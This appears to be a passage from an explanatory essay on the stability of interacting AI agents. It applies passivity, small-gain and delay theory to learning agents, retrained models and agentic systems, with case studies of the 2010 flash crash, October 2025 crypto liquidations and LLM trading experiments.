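The toy market has an output index of 1. Adding the weak seller's input index of −0.8 leaves a surplus of 0.2, while adding the strong seller's −5 leaves a shortage of 4. Adding the strong buyer's +5 gives a surplus of 6. In this simple model, the sums match the poles exactly. The strong buyer's surplus also limits the effect of outside disturbances. If news keeps pushing the price down by $1 an hour, the price settles 17 cents below normal with the strong buyer and $1 below without it.

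When traders respond to the same price, one trader's surplus of passivity can offset another's shortage. If the strong buyer and the strong seller are both active, their indices cancel, and the market's own index of 1 keeps the loop stable. But if the buyer reaches its position limit and stops trading, the pole jumps from −1 to +4 and the loop becomes unstable, even though the seller hasn't changed. A check of the indices therefore holds only while each agent with a surplus keeps responding.

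An agent's developer often won't know what other agents it will meet. Khong and van der Schaft prove that a finite-gain system whose behaviour doesn't change over time is stable in a loop with every passive finite-gain partner only if the system is itself strictly passive, meaning that it loses storage in proportion to both u² and y². Their motivation comes from robotics, where a robot interacts with objects through force and velocity, whose product is power. A robot's designer can reasonably assume that an unknown object isn't a source of power, but a trading agent's developer can't assume this about other traders, since some of them follow trends. Being passive is then not enough, because the agent may need surplus passivity to cover a shortage of unknown size in the other traders.

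### One theory for both theorems

Passivity and small gain are both cases of *dissipativity*, which Willems defined by allowing the supply rate to be any function of input and output. A supply rate of u·y gives passivity, and one of g²u² − y² gives a gain of at most g. The gain bound holds because storage can't go negative, so if a system starts with nothing stored, the total of y² can't exceed g² times the total of u².

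In *Stability criteria for large-scale systems*, Moylan and Hill (1978) noted that research on large systems had followed two apparently unrelated approaches. One looked for an energy-like function for each part, and the other assumed that each part had a finite gain. Their *Tests for stability and instability of interconnected systems* (1979) gave simple conditions based on dissipativity that include finite gain and passivity as special cases. *Feedback Stability Analysis via Dissipativity with Dynamic Supply Rates* (2022) derived the small-gain theorem, the passivity theorem and a result on passivity indices from a single theorem.

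The small-gain proof now also becomes an addition of storage functions, but with weights. Huang and colleagues show that if the weights are λ1 and λ2, the combined storage changes at a rate of at most

(λ2·g2² − λ1)·y1² + (λ1·g1² − λ2)·y2²

Positive weights can make both brackets negative exactly when g1·g2 is below 1. For example, with gains of 2 and 0.4, weights of 1 and 5 make the brackets −0.2 and −1.

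A change of variables also turns the passivity condition into a limit on gain. Van der Schaft shows that a system is passive exactly when the gain from u + y to y − u is at most 1. For the trader who buys when the price falls, with a strength of 5, the sum is 6x and the difference is 4x, so the gain is 0.67. At a strength of 500, the gain is 499/501, still below 1. For the trader who sells when the price falls, with a strength of 5, the gain is 1.5, which is above the limit. Passivity can leave an agent's strength unlimited because a stronger response in the right direction brings this gain closer to 1 but never past it.

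### What delay does

A trader who buys when the price falls but sees prices late may still be buying after the price has risen above normal. These purchases push the price further from normal, and the supply rate turns negative. However short the delay, some price swings are fast enough to put the trader out of step, so a delayed version of this trader is never passive. In the toy market, the loop with a strength of 5 becomes unstable once the delay exceeds about 22 minutes. With ten such traders, the limit is about two minutes. Extra damping that is harmless without delay can therefore destabilise a loop with delay.

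The shared-budget example from the start gives a simple rule for this:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d)

Here x is the overspend, k is the fraction of the reported overspend that the agent corrects each step, and d is the age of the report in steps. The overspend dies out exactly when k is above 0 and below 2cos(dπ/(2d+1)), as stated in *The asymptotic stability of $x_{n+1}-X_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0$* (Matsunaga, 1999). *Stability of a Delay Difference System* (Kipnis and Komissarova, 2006) credits this limit to Levin and May.

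| Age of report, in steps | Exact limit on k | Limit from passivity indices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

With current reports, an agent that corrects by 1.5 times the overspend overshoots but still settles, as the overspend goes from 10 to −5, 2.5 and −1.25. With reports that are one step old, the same agent produces overspends of 10, 10, −5, −20, −12.5, 17.5 and 36.25, and the swings keep growing.

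The last column shows how much of the guarantee remains. A running total is perfectly passive in continuous time but has a shortage when it updates in steps. In one step, x²/2 changes by ux + u²/2, which is u²/2 more than the supply ux, so the input index is −1/2. Each step of delay lowers the index by another 1. The correcting agent's output index of 1/k covers the shortage if k is below 2/(2d+1), where d is the number of steps of delay. This bound is exact when the reports are current. With delay it is stricter than necessary, and for long delays it is about 64% of the true limit.

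Some conditions guarantee stability whatever the delay, but they limit how strongly agents can respond. Kipnis and Komissarova consider a quantity that keeps a fraction a of its value each step and receives b times an earlier value. It settles whatever the delay if the absolute values of a and b add up to less than 1. If 30% of an overspend disappears on its own each step, any k below 0.3 is safe with reports of any age. The small-gain theorem gives the same limit. In *A connective stability result for interconnected passive systems* (1980), Moylan proved that arbitrary delays don't destabilize a network of passive parts if the matrix of connections is *diagonally dominant*, roughly meaning that each part's effect on itself outweighs the combined effect of the others.

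### Prices and quantities, but not text

The main obstacle to using passivity for AI agents is that it requires pairs of inputs and outputs whose product is meaningful. Price and quantity are such a pair, and so are an overspend and the cut made in response. The sign of each product shows whether the agent is opposing the disturbance or adding to it. The text messages that language-model agents exchange have no such product. The small-gain theorem needs only a size for each message, such as the number of false statements in it.

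Developers could turn a message and its reply into lists of numbers, as language models do internally, and multiply the two lists. But a large positive product would mostly mean that the reply is on the same topic as the message. A reply that repeats a false claim and one that corrects it could both score highly.

Even when the product is meaningful, the two agents' supply rates have to cancel. *Transversal Passivity* (2026) examines a variant of passivity in which the supply rates depend on errors instead of the signals the systems exchange. The cancellation can then fail, so connecting two systems that have the property may produce one that doesn't. Something similar could happen if a writing agent and a reviewing agent rated the same text on different scales, because what one gave out would no longer equal what the other took in.

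Passivity is easier to apply when language-model agents share a numerical quantity, such as the count of false statements in a common document. A reviewing agent that never adds more false statements than it removes is passive with respect to that count. However, a wrong date in a footnote adds as much to the count as a false claim that five other agents rely on in their work.

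## Do agents that learn or change meet these conditions?

The small-gain and passivity conditions assume that an agent's way of responding stays the same. A learning agent's way of responding changes with experience, so a gain measured earlier may no longer be accurate. For some kinds of learning, control theorists avoid this problem by treating the learning rule as the system and checking whether it is passive. Their proofs cover idealised learning rules, which language-model agents don't necessarily follow.

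### Learning as half of a feedback loop

Suppose many agents repeatedly choose among the same options, such as routes across a city. Each option's payoff depends on how many agents choose it, and the agents gradually shift toward options with higher payoffs. The learning rule and the game form a loop, because the learning rule uses payoffs to update the agents' choices, which then determine the next payoffs in the game.

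The game's half of this loop is well behaved if the game is *contractive*. Let x and y be any two ways of dividing the agents among the options, and let F(x) and F(y) be the resulting lists of payoffs. The game is contractive if

(x − y) · (F(x) − F(y)) ≤ 0

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009), in *Stable Games and their Dynamics*, call these games stable and attribute their good behaviour to "self-defeating externalities". When agents move from one option to another, the option they join never gains on the one they leave. Drivers who switch to a faster road slow it down, for example. An asset that becomes more profitable to buy because others are buying it breaks the condition. If the two sides are equal only when x and y are the same, the game is *strictly* contractive. It then has exactly one Nash equilibrium,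 a state in which no agent could do better by switching alone.

Fox and Shamma (2013), in *Population Games, Stable Games, and Passivity*, showed that contractive games are a special case of passive systems, and developed a matching kind of passivity for learning rules. In the version used by Park, Shamma and Martins (2018), in *Passivity and Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, a rule is passive if it has a storage function S such that

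rate of change of S ≤ (rate of change of payoffs) · (rate of change of choices)

In a contractive game, the right-hand side is never positive, so S can't rise. This is the passivity theorem applied to the signals' rates of change instead of the signals. If the rule's storage also keeps falling until the choices stop changing, the population settles. For many rules, the resting points are exactly the Nash equilibria. As with other passive systems, the proof requires no limit on how strongly agents react to differences in payoff.

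In *Passivity Analysis of Higher Order Evolutionary Dynamics and Population Games*, Mabrok and Shamma (2016) proved a kind of converse, that if a learning rule isn't passive, there is some generalised contractive game, one with its own memory, that makes it unstable. This gives developers a reason to prefer a passive rule when they don't know which game an agent will play.

Some rules have surplus passivity, which can compensate for a shortage in the game. Park and colleagues simulated a game that isn't contractive near its equilibrium. Logit, a rule with a surplus, settled, while a passive rule without one did not. They also proved that with three or more options, no rule can both have a surplus and always move toward higher payoffs, stopping only when it reaches the highest. Logit gets its surplus by keeping some randomness in its choices, so it generally settles near a Nash equilibrium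 rather than at one.

### Circling in rock-paper-scissors

Standard rock-paper-scissors is a borderline case. Hofbauer and Sandholm show that the game is strictly contractive if a win adds more to a player's payoff than a loss subtracts, and not contractive if a loss subtracts more. In the standard game the two amounts are equal, so the contractive condition holds with equality for every x and y. The only equilibrium is for a third of the agents to play each option.

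*Replicator dynamics*, one of the most studied learning rules, increases an option's share of the population in proportion to its current share and to how far its payoff exceeds the average. In standard rock-paper-scissors, this rule keeps the product of the three shares constant. A population that starts at 50%, 25% and 25% has a product of 0.031, but the product at the equilibrium of equal thirds is 0.037, so the population circles the equilibrium without ever reaching it. The rule and the game together lose no storage, like the price and stock agents that passed the same error back and forth.

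Replicator dynamics is equivalent to agents keeping a running total of each option's payoffs and favouring options with higher totals. Like any running total, it has a shortage of passivity when it updates in steps, as software agents do. If each step adds a tenth of the latest payoffs to the totals, small swings in rock-paper-scissors grow by about 0.17% a step and double after roughly 420 steps. The circle therefore becomes a slow outward spiral.

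*Higher-order* rules give the learner extra memory. In *Convergence of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics in Contractive Games*, Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma (2026) add a second signal to the running total. In their example, this signal consists of two fading memories of recent payoffs. Recent payoffs then count for more than old ones, so agents respond earlier to an option whose payoff is changing. With those settings, small swings in rock-paper-scissors halve in size about every 1.9 units of time, whereas under the standard rule they repeat every 10.9 units and never shrink.

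The proof for general contractive games covers only populations that start near an isolated equilibrium at which agents use every option. A second proof covers any starting point, but only in strictly contractive games whose payoff tables are symmetric, meaning that option A affects option B's payoff exactly as B affects A's. Some congestion games qualify, but rock-paper-scissors doesn't. Both proofs assume continuous time.

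### Low regret doesn't always mean stability

Developers often judge a learning rule by its *regret*, which is how much more the best single option would have earned than the agent did over the same period. *Passivity, No-Regret, and Convergent Learning in Contractive Games* (Abdelraouf, Piliouras and Shamma, 2025) connects regret to passivity. If a rule is passive from the payoffs to the difference between its choices and any fixed choice, its total regret cannot exceed its initial storage. For example, a replicator learner that starts with ten equally likely options has a regret of at most ln 10, or about 2.3 units of payoff, however long it runs and whatever the other agents do.

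A learning rule with limited regret provably converges to the equilibrium of any strictly contractive game. Replicator dynamics has limited regret, yet it circles in standard rock-paper-scissors because that game is contractive but not strictly contractive. Higher-order versions of these rules that add a passive correction based on the agent's own recent choices still have limited regret, and can converge in zero-sum games where the standard rules do not.

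A rule can be passive in one sense but not the other. In one test with two options, the payoff from the first oscillated between −1 and 1, and the payoff from the second was always 0.5. Four rules that are passive in Park and colleagues' sense averaged between 0.36 and 0.467, less than they would have got by always choosing the second option. Such a rule can be safe in a contractive game and still fall steadily further behind a fixed choice when payoffs change over time.

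Replicator dynamics lose their regret guarantee when payoffs are delayed. When agents responded to a smoothed, delayed version of payoffs that alternated between two options, their average payoff was −0.106, although sticking with either option would have averaged zero. But agents can still converge under some forms of delay. In *Nash Equilibrium Learning In Large Populations With First Order Payoff Modifications*, Hankins, Certório and colleagues (2025) prove convergence for a class of games in which payoffs include averaging, anticipation or a first-order approximation of a delay. Their proof needed to combine two kinds of passivity.

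These results assume that the learner sees the payoff of every option, including those it didn't choose. A trading AI agent can often work out what another trade would have earned, if it ignores its own effect on the price. But an agent that chose one supplier may never find out how the others would have performed. *On Passivity, Reinforcement Learning and Higher-Order Learning in Multi-Agent Finite Games* (Gao and Pavel, 2018) points out that a learner can use unbiased estimates of the payoffs it doesn't see. These estimates make the learning process random, and the paper's analysis covers the average course of that process.

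### Retraining on data that the model has changed

Many deployed models learn instead when their developers periodically retrain them on fresh data, which the models' own predictions may have influenced. For example, a bank's credit model affects what applicants put on their forms, and the bank then trains the next version on those forms. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) analysed this loop in *Performative Prediction*.

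The condition uses three numbers. The sensitivity ε is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model. The other two describe the training loss, which is the error that training minimizes. γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum, and β limits how much its slope changes when the data change. A shift in the data can move the best-fitting model by at most β/γ times the size of the shift. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies any difference between two versions of the model by at most εβ/γ. If ε is below γ/β, this factor is below 1, and repeated retraining converges to a single stable model.

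This is a small-gain condition. The population has a gain of ε from model to data, and the training process has a gain of β/γ from data to model.

Suppose a model forecasts the number of visitors to a shop, and the shop advertises more when the forecast is higher. Without advertising there would be 100 visitors, and each visitor in the forecast adds ε actual visitors on average. Training sets the next forecast to the latest average number of visitors, so β/γ is 1. At ε = 0.5, the forecasts are 100, 150, 175 and so on, approaching 200. At ε = 1.2, they are 100, 220, 364 and keep growing until the shop runs out of space or potential customers.

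Like other small-gain conditions, this one depends on the size of the feedback but not its sign. If forecasts put visitors off, with ε at −1.2, full retraining overshoots by more each time. But if the developer moves the forecast only halfway to each new average, the error changes sign and shrinks to a tenth of its size at every step. At ε = +1.2, halfway retraining still increases the error by 10% a step.

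Perdomo and colleagues used real credit data to simulate applicants who adjusted their details to suit the model. Retraining settled when sensitivity was low but not when it was high. A settled model is optimal for the data it produces, but another model might have produced better data. The proof also needs a strongly convex loss, which curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount. Neural networks generally don't have such a loss, so there is no γ to put into the formula for a language model.

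Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022) extended this to competing models in *Learning in Stochastic Monotone Games with Decision-Dependent Data*. Each firm retrains its own model, and every firm's model can shift every other firm's data. The firms' competition must satisfy a strict version of the contractive condition, whose strength they measure by a number α. Retraining then converges if

√(sum over firms of (βᵢεᵢ/α)²) < 1

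where εᵢ is the sensitivity of firm i's data to all the models taken together. At each round, the firms reach an equilibrium on the current data before the data change again.

The number of firms matters here much as the number of agents did for the 11 pricing agents. Suppose each firm's data shift by 0.12 for each unit of change in any one firm's model, its own included, and β/α is 1 for every firm. The left-hand side is then 0.12 times the number of firms. With eight firms it is 0.96, so they converge, but with nine it is 1.08 and convergence is no longer guaranteed, even though each firm alone would have a loop gain of only 0.12.

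### Cycles and chaos in complicated games

Simulations of learning in arbitrary games are much less reassuring. Galla and Farmer (2013), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, simulated two players choosing among many moves, with payoffs drawn at random and then fixed. The players gradually came to favour moves that would have earned high payoffs in the past. When one player's gains tended to be the other's losses and both had long memories, their strategies often cycled or moved chaotically. In the chaotic cases, tiny differences at the start led to completely different behaviour.

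In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) found that the range of learning settings that lead to a single stable outcome shrinks toward nothing as the number of players increases. They used simulations and an approximate calculation for games with many moves, and concluded that chaos and other unsettled behaviour are normal in complicated games with many players.

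This is consistent with the convergence proofs for contractive games, because random games are almost never contractive. Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that if no agent's payoff depends on how its own population behaves, a contractive game must satisfy the condition for being contractive with equality everywhere, as rock-paper-scissors does. A game between two separate players does this only if it is zero-sum after removing the parts of each player's payoff that the player can't influence. Randomly drawn payoffs have essentially no chance of meeting that requirement exactly.

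How reassuring the proofs are then depends on which games AI agents play. Agents that share roads, servers or a fixed budget mostly get in one another's way, which brings their game closer to being contractive. Games in which agents gain from doing what others do aren't contractive, and neither are many games that mix the two kinds. Random payoffs are a poor model of any particular market, but they show that convergence isn't a safe default assumption.

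Randomness in the agents' choices can restore convergence. Gao and Pavel study learners that gradually forget old payoffs and choose among options with a *temperature*, T. If one option's score is higher than another's by T, the learners choose it about 2.7 times as often, so a high temperature makes choices more random. Above some temperature, these learners converge even in games that aren't contractive, because the surplus of passivity in their choices makes up for the game's shortage.

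In rock-paper-scissors where a win gains 1 and a loss costs 2, this balance guarantees settling for any T above 0.5. Small swings around the equilibrium already die out above about 0.17, a third of what the guarantee requires. Consistent with this, Galla and Farmer found chaos when the rate of forgetting was low relative to the strength of response to payoffs, a ratio that acts as a temperature in their learning rule. The drawback is that a learner at a high temperature often picks options it has good reason to think are worse.

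### Agents that change their tools, workflows or goals

A language-model agent can change its behaviour without any retraining. It may call a different tool, add a checking step or decide that it has misunderstood its goal. Ali Eslami and Jiangbo Yu's *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* brings these changes into control theory by sorting agents according to what they can alter while running:

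| Level | What the agent can alter | Added requirement for stability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | None |
| 2 | Its parameters and memory | It adapts slowly enough |
| 3 | Which tool or strategy it uses | It doesn't switch too often |
| 4 | How its components connect | It doesn't reorganise too often |
| 5 | Its goals and its own design | It revises them slowly enough |

Each level includes the powers of those before it, and long delays tighten the requirements.

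Switching between strategies can cause instability even if each strategy is stable by itself. In Eslami and Yu's simulated example, an energy-like measure of the error decays at a rate of 0.609 per second under either of two strategies. But the measure is defined differently for each strategy, so each switch can multiply it by up to 2.2. An increase that large takes about 1.3 seconds to decay. If the agent keeps switching sooner than that, the error may grow even though each choice seems reasonable at the time. In their simulations, instability began when the time between switches was between 1.2 and 1.35 seconds, close to the calculated limit.

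Eslami and Yu prove that the system is stable if the decay rate exceeds the combined cost of adaptation, goal revision, delay, switching and reorganisation. They call this a stability budget. They worked it out for two simulated runs in which each switch was also a reorganisation, so the two have a single cost:

| | Stable run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| Decay rate | 0.609 | 0.609 |
| Cost of adaptation | 0.120 | 2.800 |
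| Cost of delay | 0.075 | 0.500 |
| Cost of switching | 0.197 | 1.971 |
| Left over | 0.217 | −4.662 |

Because all these effects reduce the same stability margin, an agent that adapts faster must switch less often. With the stable run's adaptation and delay, the minimum average time between switches rises from 1.3 to 1.9 seconds. Delay has an especially large effect in this example. A total delay of 0.24 seconds would use up the whole margin, and a language model may take longer than that to produce a sentence. Slower systems can tolerate longer delays, so a model that takes several seconds to respond might safely adjust a greenhouse's temperature but not balance a drone.

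Eslami and Yu treat a negative balance as a reliable early sign of instability. The evidence for this is thin, since they tested the full budget on one run well inside the limit and one far outside it. They also describe the condition as conservative, so some stable systems will have a negative balance too. A positive balance is more informative, provided the numbers used to calculate it are right.

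The main difficulty is getting those numbers for a language model. This requires limits on how quickly its behaviour can change and how much each change could disturb the rest of the system, in every possible situation. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that this may be hard and leave methods for doing it to later work.

The proof covers only one agent, so the model treats messages from other agents as outside inputs, and the paper sets their ambiguity to zero. If two agents' messages change each other's strategies, neither agent's budget includes that feedback loop. Two agents with positive balances could still make each other unstable, as two booksellers' programs did even though each would have settled on its own.

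### When a model's error comes back

The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* proposes handling uncertainty about the model by keeping it out of the fast part of the system, rather than by limiting how it may change. The language model occasionally adjusts goals, limits or settings, while a conventional controller with proven stability handles the moment-to-moment work. Any errors in those adjustments count as the outside disturbance described earlier, so their effect is bounded if the errors themselves are bounded.

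The survey calls this "a design template, not a theorem", because each application has to supply its own bound on the error. It concedes that no such bound is generally available. A language model can be confident and wrong, so its stated confidence doesn't show how large its errors are.

An error bound that holds with high probability on each call can still be likely to fail at least once over many calls. If each call independently has a 99% chance of staying within the limit, the chance that at least one of 500 calls exceeds it is over 99%. The loop may recover from an occasional large error, depending on how large it is and whether the next errors are independent of it.

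When several agents interact, disturbances to one agent often don't come entirely from outside the group. According to the survey, one agent's false statement can spread to others before anyone detects it. The disturbance a second agent receives is then partly the first agent's output, even if it looks external. If the second agent replies, its reply carries the error back to the first.

A small calculation shows what the outside-disturbance assumption can hide. Let the system's departure from normal be at most 2 times the model's error, and let the model's error be at most 1 when everything is normal. If the error really comes from outside, the departure is at most 2. Now suppose that the model adds 0.3 to its error for each unit of departure. The bound on the departure is then

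2 / (1 − 2 × 0.3) = 5

If the model adds 0.5 instead of 0.3, the loop gain is 1 and there is no bound at all.

Testing the model on clean, ordinary inputs would give an error limit of 1 in all three cases. To tell them apart, testers would have to give the model the kind of confused messages and wrong figures it would receive after something had gone wrong, and measure how much worse it performs.

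## Do trading agents amplify each other?

Trading agents that sell when prices fall can amplify each other, because each agent's selling lowers the price the others respond to. Programs with fixed rules have very probably done this in real markets. The evidence on agents that run on language models so far comes from simulations, in which most of the agents steadied prices when their information was accurate.

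### A loop through the price

Suppose that each share sold, net of purchases, lowers the price by λ, and that agents together sell Φ more shares for each $1 fall in the price. An outside shock first lowers the price by s. The agents respond by selling Φs shares, which lowers the price by another λΦs. If m stands for λΦ, the second fall is ms, the third is m²s, and the total is

s + ms + m²s + … = s / (1 − m)

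This holds when m is between −1 and 1. The multiplier m is a signed loop gain, which is positive when agents sell as prices fall and negative when they buy.

For example, suppose the price falls 10 cents for every 1,000 shares of net selling. If agents sell 5,000 more shares for each $1 fall, m is 0.5, and a $1 shock leads to further falls of 50 cents, 25 cents and so on, for a total of $2. If they sell 9,000 more shares for each $1 fall, m is 0.9 and the total is $10. The price takes six rounds of selling after the shock to fall about half that far. Small changes in m matter more as m approaches 1. Raising m from 0.5 to 0.55 adds 22 cents to the total fall, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds $10.

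*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) derives the same formula for investors whose programs sell shares as losses mount. Such a program might keep three times as much in shares as the investor can still afford to lose. If $60 of a $100 portfolio is in shares, a 1% fall in share prices costs 60 cents, so the target holding drops by three times that, or $1.80. The price fall has already taken 60 cents off the holding, so the program sells the other $1.20. m rises with the fraction of the market that such investors own, and reaches 1 at some critical fraction.

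### When the buyers leave

Φ is a net figure, so agents who buy when the price falls reduce it. Suppose the sellers alone would give an m of 1.2 and the buyers contribute −0.7. Then m is 0.5, and a $1 shock grows to $2. If the buyers respond half as strongly, m rises to 0.85 and the shock grows to $6.67. If the buyers leave, m is 1.2, and each round of selling is 20% larger than the last until something else stops it.

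Buyers who withdraw can also raise λ, because with fewer buy orders waiting, each sale moves the price further. If λ doubles while the buyers respond half as strongly, m is 1.7 instead of 0.85.

In *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, Aldridge (2026) proves that this withdrawal can be sudden in a model of a crypto market where a formula sets the price. Some traders follow the herd, buying after a rise and selling after a fall. Others care only about profit, and they don't damp price swings because they earn more by joining the herd than by opposing it. Market makers, who earn a margin by standing ready to trade, do damp the swings. But once the amount of money following the herd passes a threshold, all the market makers leave, and they return only when that amount has fallen well below the threshold.

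The herd in this model trades the same amount however large the last price move was, so price moves can't grow without limit, but falls last longer. When the herd moves the price as much as a typical piece of news does, a run of falling prices lasts 6.3 periods on average. If the same number of traders oppose each move instead, the run lasts 1.2 periods. Volatility is identical in the two markets, so measuring it doesn't show which kind of feedback is present.

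### Why similar agents are riskier

Agents can raise Φ without selling more in total if they sell at the same point. Suppose 50 agents each sell once, when the price has fallen by that agent's limit, and each sale lowers the price by another 0.1 percentage points. In one market, the limits are spread evenly between 0 and 10%. In the other, they all lie between 2% and 3%.

| Fall caused by outside news | Final fall, limits spread out | Final fall, limits close together |
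|---|---|---|
| 1.9% | 3.8% | 1.9% |
| 2.1% | 4.2% | 7.1% |
| 4.0% | 8.0% | 9.0% |

With the limits spread out, each percentage point of fall triggers five agents, so m is 0.5. With the limits close together, m is 0 until the fall reaches 2%, then jumps to 5 and stays there until every agent has sold. A test of the second market with a 1.9% fall would show no amplification, but an initial fall of 2.1% would end more than 5 points lower than one of 1.9%.

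### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the joint report on this crash by two US regulators, the SEC and the CFTC. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the price of the shares it owned.

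The company used a program that sold contracts at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes. According to the regulators, the company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, partly by hand and partly with programs that also considered price and time.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds and rarely hold much, were among the first buyers and built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these and traded nearly 140,000 contracts in total, according to the passage of the report reproduced in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010). As volume rose, the mutual fund's program sold faster, although the market had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier orders. The futures price fell about 3% in those minutes.

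The fast traders then passed contracts among themselves, which the regulators called a "hot potato" effect. In the 14 seconds up to 2:45:27, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading, but increased their combined holding by only about 200, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. By 2:45:28, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's safeguard then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and by 3:08 it had nearly returned to its level before the drop.

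Individual shares kept falling for longer. Falling prices triggered many small investors' stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level, and there were few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

These events contain two possible loops. In one, as in the model above, falling prices trigger stop-loss orders, and the resulting sales push prices down further. In the other, the mutual fund's program sold more when trading volume rose, and its sales added to that volume. At a rate of 9%, this volume loop has a gain above 1 if each contract sold leads to more than about 11 contracts of trading in the next minute. Nobody has reported that number for 6 May, but the hot-potato trading made a high number more likely.

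### The dispute over what caused it

CME, which runs the exchange, objected that the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while the company was selling. This objection is weak if traders were repeatedly reselling the same contracts to each other, because volume is then a poor measure of how many traders wanted to keep what they bought.

Kirilenko and colleagues looked instead at holdings, using records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May across more than 15,000 accounts. They classed the 16 busiest intermediaries as high-frequency traders. These traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500, so neither group could have absorbed much of a 75,000-contract sale. Both groups resemble the strong buyer in the toy market who reached a position limit.

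The fast traders' buying and selling had about the same relationship to the price during the fall as on the previous three days, so they seem not to have behaved differently in the crash, whereas the market makers did. But the fast traders' normal behaviour wasn't necessarily stabilising, because on ordinary days they already tended to buy in seconds when prices rose and sell in seconds when prices fell, while market makers did the reverse. Kirilenko and colleagues caution that price and holdings determine each other, so this pattern can't show which caused which. It also fits traders who are good at spotting a price move a second early.

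Other researchers explain the crash differently. Menkveld and Yueshen argue that the trading that normally keeps the E-mini's price in line with a matching share fund may have broken down. Easley and colleagues found abnormal order flow hours before the crash. Nanex, a data company, argued that the mutual fund never submitted orders for immediate execution, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that about half of its orders were market orders, which execute immediately. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the industry also found the official account unconvincing.

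The timing of the sale suggests that the sale wasn't the whole cause of the crash. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, so it sold the other 40,000 after the pause, while the price was recovering. If steady selling had been enough to cause the crash, the price should have kept falling. A feedback loop that the pause interrupted would explain the recovery, but so would a brief shortage of buyers. The 2010 crash is therefore good evidence that fixed-rule agents can amplify each other, but not a measurement of m.

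### Forced selling in October 2025

Crypto exchanges let traders borrow much of the money for a purchase. Suppose a trader puts in $100, borrows $900 and buys $1,000 worth of a coin. A 5% fall wipes out half of the trader's own money. To protect the loan, the exchange's program may then sell the entire holding, which pushes the price down and can trigger the next trader's forced sale. Without the loan, the trader would own $100 worth of the coin and the exchange would have no reason to sell it. Borrowing therefore raises Φ both by increasing the amount to be sold and by making the sale automatic. The theoretical paper *Bubbles and Market Crashes* classifies such liquidations, along with stop-loss orders, as positive-feedback trading.

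On 10 October 2025, exchanges forcibly closed leveraged positions during a crash across the crypto market. Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, studied hourly prices for three coins over nearly two years. All three had their worst hour at 21:00 UTC that day, when AAVE fell 14%, SUI 22% and Ethereum Classic 28%. (The paper gives these as log returns of −15.4%, −24.9% and −32.5%.)

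A liquidation program that reacts to the price and also moves it is part of a feedback loop by design. It is harder to tell how much that loop added to the price falls in October 2025, because bad news that hit every coin at once would also make them fall together. Hourly prices don't show when forced sales took place or how far each one moved the market. Aldridge and colleagues also trained learning agents on these prices, but their trades didn't affect the price, so that part of the study couldn't have produced a loop.

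### Language-model traders in the laboratory

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested whether language models herd by repeating an experiment that other researchers had run with 32 financial professionals. Each trader gets a private hint about whether an asset is worth a lot or a little, sees the trading history and decides what to do. Herding means ignoring the hint to follow the market.

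The results are averages across Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 Instruct 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. Depending on the version of the experiment, the models made rational decisions, meaning ones based on their private hint, 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. The models disregarded their hint because of earlier trades in 0–9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for humans. When the models did this, they traded against the trend.

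This caution depended on the instructions. When Hansen and Lee added guidance on making the most profitable decision, the models did follow others when it was profitable, though still reluctantly. A trading firm would probably give its agents similar guidance. Colours also affected the models' decisions, very few of which were rational when red stood for good news and green for bad. The experiment measures how much an agent's trade depends on earlier ones, which is one part of a feedback loop.

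Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, tested a complete feedback loop, in which the agents' orders set the price they saw in the next period. Each market had 20 copies of one model, which traded for 30 periods. Each copy started with four shares and 100 units of cash. Each period, a share paid 0.4 or 1 with equal probability, and cash earned 5%. At the end, each share could be redeemed for 14. The average payment of 0.7 was 5% of 14, the same return as cash, so a share was worth 14 throughout. When people trade in markets of this kind, prices often rise far above that value and then crash.

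The square root of the mean squared price error gives a typical distance from the true value:

| Traders | Typical distance from 14 |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 |
| All six models together | 2.4 |
| Humans | 20.7 |

Most of these loops were well damped, but Grok-2's markets still produced a bubble and a crash, and GPT-3.5's prices climbed steadily without crashing. When Henning and colleagues put four agents of each model in the same market, prices stayed near the share's value of 14 in two of three runs and formed a bubble in the third. Unlike real traders, the agents could work out this value from their instructions, which would make it easy to tell when to buy.

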